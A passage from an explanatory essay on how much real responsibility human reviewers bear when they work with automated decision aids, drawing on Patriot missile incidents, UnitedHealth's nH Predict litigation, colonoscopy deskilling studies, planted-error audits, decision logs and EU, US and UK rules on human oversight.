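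Suppose an alert tells the operator to flush a container that she remembers as full. The alert is so much more reliable than her memory that the chance of a false alert is still only 0.22%. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels in milk and detergent, so obeying the alert costs her employer 11 shekels on average. Climbing up to check holds up production, which costs about 750 shekels if the container is empty, or 748 on average. She should therefore always flush the container, although most of the staff the researchers asked would hold her fully responsible if the alert was false and the milk was ruined.

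But the zero is an average, and it hides the case that mattered. In the incident the researchers described to the staff, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour before the alert and was out of the room when it came. A full container normally lasts four hours. Checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and anyone who knew about the recent filling would have put that chance far higher. The factory could show the filling time next to the alert.

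Giving the operator information that the machine lacks seems the best way out of the dilemma. Douer and Meyer note that people have a significant share in decisions only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A display of filling times would give the dairy operator good grounds to overrule the few wrong alerts, whereas a target for her share would only reward her for overruling correct ones.

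An employer could also meet a target by making the tool worse. In the second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave the students another machine with the same sensitivity but a very cautious threshold, so it caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones. The machine's red light was now much weaker evidence of a defect, which left the students much more to decide. The ideal share rose from 12% to 73%, and the students' actual share rose from 43% to 85%.

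### Judging one past decision

Entropy describes a pattern over many decisions, on the assumption that the operator and the machine behave in much the same way throughout. Inquiries usually concern one decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorized deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, question whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turned out to be right, since anti-fraud systems produce so many false ones.

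They propose two calculations for such cases, and their worked example can be applied to a bank employee. Suppose one in five of the transactions she examines is fraudulent, and the system flags the one in front of her. The chance of fraud is 72% based on the flag alone and 1% based on her own evidence alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, much closer to her estimate than to the system's. The Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, puts her share of the information behind the decision at 79%, even though the system is generally more accurate than she is.

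The other calculation rates how reasonable her action was. If a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed fraud loses 20, then letting the transaction through has an expected value of 7.6 points and blocking it has an expected value of −8.4. Letting it through therefore scores 100% for reasonableness, even if the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, as 8% of such transactions will. This quantifies the difference between being accountable for an outcome and being accountable for relying on a tool.

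The numbers are less reliable than they look. The 79% is based on the assumption that she weighed the evidence correctly, and nobody will have recorded how likely she thought fraud was. The reasonableness score for the worse choice also depends on the scale used for the points. Blocking the transaction scores almost zero here, but would score 20% in the same case if all the points were divided by ten. An inquiry would probably learn more from estimating the three probabilities than from either score, because making those estimates requires finding out how often such warnings are false and what the employee could see.

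In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) ask whether a bad outcome would also have happened if people had decided alone. They consider systems that settle a case when they are confident and pass it to a person when they are not. The person who decided is responsible only if the system passed the case on and people alone would have made the same mistake. Otherwise, responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on.

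This is useful for finding fault with a filter, but it is harsh on the operator. It holds her responsible for exactly those mistakes that people would have made anyway, for which "I couldn't have known" may be a good excuse. The scheme also has no clear place for automation bias. A doctor may misjudge a case that she would have judged correctly alone, because the machine's output misled her. The rule that Qi and colleagues propose would make the AI and the designer responsible, even if she could easily have checked.

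### Override rates, checking time and files opened

Most employers will use a simpler measure, the override rate, which is the share of the machine's outputs that the operator rejects. It is usually already in the records. Maria overruled the software on 18 of the 1,000 claims and Tom on 140, but these figures mean little without knowing how often the software was wrong. Suppose a later audit shows that it got 50 claims wrong. Maria must then have let at least 32 mistakes through. Tom must have overruled the software at least 90 times when it was right, so he made more mistakes than it would have made without him. Even if a reviewer had overruled it exactly 50 times, the total would not show whether those were the 50 claims it got wrong.

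*Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Never overriding is a sensible warning sign where the machine's mistakes are common and visible, but the dairy operator would fail this test while doing her job correctly. Frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at the reasons for each correction and the time spent, and having someone review actual cases.

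The time a reviewer spends on a file is most informative when it is very short. If a file takes four minutes to read and she approves it in ten seconds, she did not read it. If the queue allows her only two minutes per file, she lacks the time to read it, and the person to question is whoever set the pace. A long time proves little, since she may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

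A log of which documents she opened is also one-sided evidence. It gives strong evidence that she did not check a claim against an invoice she never opened, but it cannot show that she checked the invoices she did open. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model check AI-written financial briefs containing planted errors against the companies' filings. The model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line exposing the error. In all 16 reviews where it missed the error, it had never opened such a line. People with the evidence in front of them are less reliable than that model, as the students in Skitka's flight simulations showed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for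 evidence that would have revealed a fault.

These figures cover only the cases that reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that staff read about 50 of them. Staff could review those 50 very well and still have almost no share in what happens to the rest.

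### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone plants among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Seeding tests this directly, while the other measures give only indirect evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this sort of testing with checklists. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has been trained, but needs a test to establish whether the reviewer notices a wrong output and overrides it.

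Suppose an insurer plants 50 errors over several months and a reviewer catches 35. Her catch rate is 70%, but luck strongly affects a sample this small. A reviewer with a long-run rate of 60% would still catch 35 or more about one time in ten. The 95% interval, the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 56% to 81%. The insurer could safely conclude that she is checking and that she misses a substantial number of errors, but not that she is worse than a colleague who caught 40. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take more than 300 planted errors, which is feasible for a whole department but rarely for one person.

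The insurer also has to count the reviewer's objections to claims that the software got right. A reviewer who rejects every output would catch all 50 errors. One who tosses a coin would catch about 25, but her rejection of about half of the correct outputs would reveal that she was guessing.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 AI models review computer-chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. This may be because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in code that all looks right. People may differ from models, but the same explanation could apply to them. For example, a planted invoice dated two days before the leak is easier to spot than a plausible invoice for work that nobody did. Frequent planting also makes errors more common than in ordinary work, and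 people find common things more easily than rare ones. For both reasons, the 70% probably overstates the share of real errors she catches.

A record of real errors can help check that estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record whether each defect in AI-produced work was found during review, after review, or once the work was in use. If an insurer's reviewers found 60 real errors in a year and complaints later revealed another 40, the reviewers caught at most 60%, because some errors will never have been found. Neither method works well where people disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A decision that half of the experts would call correct can't be used as a planted error.

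A catch rate can show what was reasonable to expect of a reviewer, but it describes her usual work, so it can't establish whether she was careless with one particular claim. If experienced reviewers with enough time catch 90% of misread invoices and she caught none, she should explain why. If they catch only 20%, missing one is normal, and the insurer should explain why it relied on reviewers to find them.

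## What must the organisation provide for the operator's review to be real?

A reviewer who misses most of the planted errors may be careless, or she may have had only 40 seconds to check each file. Her employer sets her hours and caseload, trains her, judges her work and decides what the system records. Poor choices about any of these can turn her review into a formality, even if she is conscientious.

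### Time

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Cummings, citing an Army briefing, wrote that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. But according to the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched the missile themselves.

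The minute helped them little because they had few ways to discover that the computer was wrong. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, so a jet descending to land could also meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault and did not answer the battery's query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the US investigation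 found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined.

Better information about the odds might have given the crew a reason to hesitate. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of fighting and nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the crews afterwards, counted 11 engagements by US units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes were a tiny fraction of the flights but 18% of the US engagements.

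The other mistake happened after commanders had tried to allow time for a second look before each launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), crews therefore left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying the launchers also let them fire without a second look. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

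An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. The Air Force then required Patriot units to get its approval before firing, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to wait for approval, so the new rule largely removed Patriot from combat. Adding a reviewer does not help when a threat leaves no time for review, so someone more senior has to decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode, and be accountable for that decision.

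Most reviewers work through a queue, and their employer can calculate whether they have enough time. Suppose a system makes 400 recommendations a day and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking them all takes 10 hours, so a reviewer with six hours can check 240. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, there are eight errors, and about five will be among the 240. If she catches 70% of the errors she sees, she stops about three of the eight. She could instead spend 54 seconds on each of the 400, but to stop as many errors she would have to catch 42% of them at that speed.

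The machine could also rank the cases by uncertainty, so that she spends her six hours on the doubtful ones. Like a confidence rating, this helps only if the machine assigns high uncertainty to the cases it gets wrong. The middle two rows of the table compare a good ranking with a bad one, using invented figures.

| Cases she checks | Errors among them | Errors she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 240 at random | 4.8 | 3.4 |
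| The 240 most uncertain, if the machine usually doubts its wrong answers | 7 | 4.9 |
| The 240 most uncertain, if it is often confident when wrong | 3 | 2.1 |
| All 400, in ten hours | 8 | 5.6 |

With a good ranking, the operator does nearly as well in six hours as she would in ten. But she can't tell whether the ranking is good from the doubtful cases alone. She also needs to review some of the confident ones, and a random 24 of them would take 36 minutes.

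Under either ranking, 160 recommendations a day go unread. If her name goes on those too, she is accountable for decisions she never saw. Her employer could hire a second reviewer, or hold the unread cases back and let the backlog grow by 160 a day. It could also let them through under the name of the manager who set the staffing level. They would still be unreviewed, but the record would be honest about who was responsible.

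Software that speeds up review needs the same scrutiny. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a tool for deciding whether to cover treatment, which a committee at the insurer UnitedHealthcare approved in 2021. In tests, the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes, though a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. Reviewers may have saved that time because they no longer had to search for documents or because they no longer read them, and the average doesn't show which.

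### Authority and incentives

UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, also owns naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public health insurance for older Americans. naviHealth's program nH Predict compares a patient with 6 million others in a database and predicts, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

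Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the program for the health news site STAT in 2023. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old patient with a shattered shoulder, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes from that time, she could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

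The reporters later found that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. According to the Online Journalism Awards entry *Denied by AI*, employees were under pressure to keep almost exactly to the projections or lose their jobs. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. An overall target allows exceptions, but not many. If a case manager had 20 patients with projected stays of 15 days each, she could exceed the projections by only three days in total. If one patient needed ten days more than projected, others would have to go home early for her to meet the target.

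The companies deny that the algorithm decides anything. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), they say that care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve care but can't refuse it. A coordinator who is unsure refers the case to a physician, and only physicians deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan for discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing a stay, but the companies say the final choice of date rests on clinical judgment.

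This division of labour would be reasonable if the coordinators were free to disagree with the projection. But a coordinator under pressure to meet the target has a reason to review a stay early and refer it to a physician, even if she never refuses anything herself. The physician could still correct this by reassessing the patient independently. In Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified. This is weak evidence about what UnitedHealth's physicians do, because it happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.

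A lawsuit by patients and their families may settle the matter. They are suing UnitedHealth for breach of contract because its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the defendants to hand over records of how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, and papers from the board that reviews the defendants' use of AI. The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. The case was still open in August, when the defendants asked to add a defence through UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026).

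The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for advance approval of post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The companies deny that physicians ever relied on nH Predict to refuse such requests, and the Senate staff acknowledged that the data did not show whether software or people were behind the refusals.

Whatever the court decides, a target for agreement with a machine is a bad way to judge a reviewer, because it penalises her for correcting the machine's mistakes as much as for making her own. An employer could instead have an independent clinician reassess a sample of her cases and count how often care was cut too early or continued too long. Appeals also help to identify errors, though few patients appeal. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore predicting which refusals patients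 would appeal and which appeals they would win. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals before issuing them, or to find bad refusals that nobody will challenge. The reviewers' managers should therefore have to state how they intend to use the predictions.

### Skill

A reviewer with enough time and freedom to decide must also be able to do the work she is checking. The best-known evidence that an aid can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

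The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

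Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that experienced doctors could lose so much skill in three months. He pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before adopting it. Since these systems usually raise detection, something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

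The study also casts doubt on the usual remedy, regular work without the machine. The doctors did 47% of their later examinations unaided, so if the AI did cause their decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided sessions are still worth having because they let a hospital measure whether its doctors are getting worse, but they deprive some patients of the aid. Having the doctor search first and then see the AI's marks would give her practice without depriving any patient of the aid.

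Military crews can lose skills that their training doesn't exercise. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied" because training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army put less experienced people in the crews and shortened their training, apparently because the automation had performed so well. The training consisted largely of rote drills. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

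Hawley recommends that crews practise on hard cases in which the system is wrong, so that they learn when to question it. He warns that simulators help less than people hope, because the situations that most need a skilled human are the hardest to simulate. Crews also need to stay in the job long enough to become good at it, which the Army's routine postings prevented. The Army added exercises based on the 2003 incidents, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found in three successive rounds of tests that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

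People who start their careers with a machine may never acquire the skill. Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students about a collision-avoidance assistant in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Some feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves. This is opinion, not a measured loss, but it suggests that beginners need a period of unaided work before they get the aid, while experienced staff need practice to keep the skills they have.

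### The reviewer's capacity

The budget of 240 cases was based on the reviewer working as well in her sixth hour as in her first. If she catches 70% of errors in the first four hours and 40% in the last two, she stops 2.9 errors instead of 3.4. Ranking cases by the machine's uncertainty doesn't prevent this decline, because the ranking contains no information about her.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026) make this criticism of cyber defence in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. AI agents now investigate suspicious events and write out their reasoning for a person to check, but they produce these explanations faster than anyone can read them. Even before this, according to a 2023 survey the paper cites, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with two thirds of them. At 90 seconds each, checking every alert would take 14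 people a full eight-hour shift. The teams also reported that 83% of the alerts were false, so people sensibly learn to ignore whole categories of them, and then miss the rare real one.

The paper's example is a sailor on a submarine who handles weapons and tracks other vessels while monitoring a network of nearly a thousand devices. Signs of a break-in appear in the same list as notices about printer software, and some alerts cannot be cleared at sea. The sailor is busiest when the submarine is near the surface among many other ships, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage.

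Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how busy the crew is from data the submarine already collects. More than 15 tracked vessels, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load. The system would then hold back minor alerts and show the sailor only the riskiest step in an agent's reasoning instead of the whole chain. It would raise alerts more readily when communications are open, because an attacker could get in through them. When the sailor can't resolve a serious case and the submarine can transmit, the system would pass the case to a team ashore.

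The paper hypothesises that these signals predict how well people review, but nobody has tested this. A system that hides more from a tired person could also hide the one alert that mattered. Conklin and colleagues would therefore keep every hidden case for later audit and regularly make the sailor review some cases in full. These safeguards seem necessary, but a later audit won't stop an intrusion as it happens, and the sailor can't fairly answer for an alert that the system withheld.

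An insurer has an easier problem. It already knows how long each reviewer has been working and how many cases are waiting, and most claims can wait until morning, so it can slow the software to the speed at which people can check its work. If managers let AI agents work faster than that, they have decided that people will not check some of the work, and they should be the ones to answer for it.

### What a decision log must contain

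An organisation can show that it met these conditions only if it kept the right records. The Defense Science Board found that data were often too limited to establish exactly what had gone wrong when Patriot units and friendly aircraft fired on each other. The Vincennes inquiry also had no record of what the senior officers had on their screens. A useful log must cover both the machine and the person. The table shows such a log for an invented nursing-home patient whose coordinator disagrees with a predicted discharge date.

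| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The machine's output, with the software version and any stated uncertainty | Discharge predicted for day 17, range 12 to 29; version 4.2 |
| The data it used, and when they were collected | Assessment from day 2; the therapist's note of day 14 was not included |
| What the operator's screen displayed and what she opened | Prediction and summary displayed; therapist's note opened, pain chart not opened |
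| When the case arrived, when she opened it and when she decided | 9:02, 14:40 and 14:46, with 31 cases waiting |
| Her own view before she saw the output, if the procedure asks for one | Not ready to leave |
| Her decision and her reason, whether she agreed or refused | Refused: patient cannot use the toilet alone |
| What happened to her decision | Manager reversed it the next day, citing the prediction; patient appealed and won |

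Without the last row, the log would make the coordinator look responsible for a discharge she opposed. The number of waiting cases matters for a similar reason, because six minutes should be judged differently when the queue is empty. If the system filters cases, the log also needs an entry for each case that no person saw.

The reason is the hardest item to get right. If the reviewer has to give one only when she refuses, agreeing becomes easier than refusing. But if she has six hours and must spend 20 seconds explaining each decision, she can check 196 cases instead of 240, and she will probably start pasting in the same sentence. A better compromise might be to have her mark the evidence she relied on with one click for every decision, and write a reason for a random sample of agreements and refusals. The automatic record of what she opened is still important, because even sincere reasons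 can be wrong.

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, suggest testing a military system partly by the share of its recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. An organisation could test its log similarly, by picking old decisions at random and asking someone who was not there to reconstruct them from the log. It would soon learn which items the log is missing, while the people involved may still remember them.

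The organisation must also keep the records for years. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce some documents from as far back as 2017, and in that time software versions disappear and staff leave. Patients need to see the records sooner. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told STAT's reporters that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. A patient who sees the report while she is still in the nursing home can point out, for example, that it was based on an assessment from her second day there.

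## Who answers in law when a supported decision goes wrong?

A good log can show why an insurer stopped paying for a patient's care, but it doesn't settle who must compensate her. Companies have to follow regulations when they build and supervise a decision-support system, and liability law determines afterwards who pays for any harm. A hospital can follow every regulation and still lose in court, because the court looks at how its staff treated one particular patient.

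### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts most of its duties on the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. It mentions the operator mainly as someone they must equip. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, reject that output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement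 for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and tell people when certain kinds of high-risk AI help to make decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for a legal dispute. Frances Walter, for example, waited more than a year for a judge to rule that her insurer owed her for nursing-home care.

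*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that the system be able to record events automatically. It sets minimum contents for the log only for biometric identification, where the log must name the people who checked a match. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and times are insufficient because they don't record how people exercised oversight. That seems right, since such a log could be complete and still not show whether a coordinator had opened the therapist's note.

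These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in one annex to the Act, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring tool sold before the deadline could stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

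Some operators will get no help from these articles. The Act excludes military systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the insurance uses on the high-risk list as risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. Software that scores a claim for a burst pipe would probably fall outside that list.

### A duty to make people aware of their own bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 gives the duty to address it to the supplier, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the employer controls. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so they argue for reading the two articles together, which would give employers a share of the duty.

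Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that suppliers will try to create awareness just by adding a warning to the instructions. The experiments with AI-trained doctors and with the word "Verify" on a screen suggest that this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier would require measures that work, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

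A breach would be hard to prove. One wrong decision doesn't show that the operator was biased, since careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions and the time stamps on decisions.

Sometimes nobody can establish the right answer. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the supplier's 80% minimum. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law isn't based on that percentage.

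Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Planting known errors in ordinary work would be cheaper than re-enacting a disputed decision as an experiment, at least where experts agree on the right answers.

A supplier can also avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. No authority checks that decision before the system goes on sale. Automation bias can make such a tool decisive in practice, but the duty to address the bias applies only to systems classed as high-risk.

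### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, how closely the government regulates clinical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check it. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the current policy.

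Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines, and its purpose must be to support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

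Software that searches mammograms for cancer therefore remains a device, however well it explains its results. So does a program that predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce the device rules against a comparable program that predicts risk without that short time frame.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, what inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated it. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Considering these factors is sensible, because an explanation is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it.

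When software meets the test, the doctor's review partly replaces the regulator's. But the test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and the developer doesn't have to show that doctors catch its mistakes. Those mistakes can be hard to see one patient at a time, as with the sepsis model described earlier.

### Scores that settle the decision

European data-protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and consent. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA could therefore fall under the restriction even though the bank made the final decision. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the restriction by having a bank employee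 sign each loan refusal.

As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, this holds even if the bank's employee had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight articles and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law.

Under the ruling, evidence of how staff use a score in practice is important. If a bank's staff refuse 98% of applicants below a certain score, the bank will struggle to deny that they draw strongly on the score. A low operator's share on Douer and Meyer's measure could support the same argument, although it alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

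Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

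The Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score and always accepts it should fail the test. The result is harder to predict for a reviewer who has the whole file and a working override but only 40 seconds to decide.

The table compares these rules as conditions for designing a system.

| Rule | Presence of a person | Ability to understand and refuse | Proof that review works |
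|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required for high-risk systems | Required, along with training, authority and support | Not expressly required, though oversight must be effective |
| FDA test for excluded software | The user must be a health professional | She must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | Not required |
| SCHUFA ruling | Not enough to make the decision human | Not enough if the score settles the result in practice | No set test, but evidence of what staff do would matter |
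| UK test | Needed, but not enough unless meaningful | Probably needed, though the Act does not define "meaningful" | No set test, but an organisation may need evidence |

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. California's law on AI-written police reports doesn't either, although it requires the first draft to be kept, which lets others see what the officer changed. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that several American states are adding human review to their rules for government AI, and warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because that person is present.

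### The moral crumple zone

If review is weak in practice but complete on paper, the operator is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the moral crumple zone. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish says the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

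One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. They raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the readings as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

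Elish objected to accounts that blamed the crash mainly on the pilots, because the automation had given them little practice for taking over from it. But the pilots did make serious mistakes, and other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and recovered. The idea of a moral crumple zone is therefore a reason to find out who else could have prevented an accident, but it doesn't by itself excuse the operator. The idea fits the Patriot officer better, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

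*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) associates negligence with an operator who follows a machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. The paper would not call an error automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it.

In an experiment with a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. Malpractice law usually compares a professional with competent colleagues. If three out of four colleagues make the same mistake with the same display, and far fewer make it without the display, whoever designed or chose the display is more to blame than the professional who used it.

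### How observers judge the operator

People who judge an operator afterwards may not make that comparison. Douer and Meyer ran an experiment in which one person in each pair worked with an automated aid and the other watched. The observers gave too little weight to the aid's abilities when they judged how much the user had contributed. Douer and Meyer warned that managers could therefore blame people for bad results when those people had been right to trust the system.

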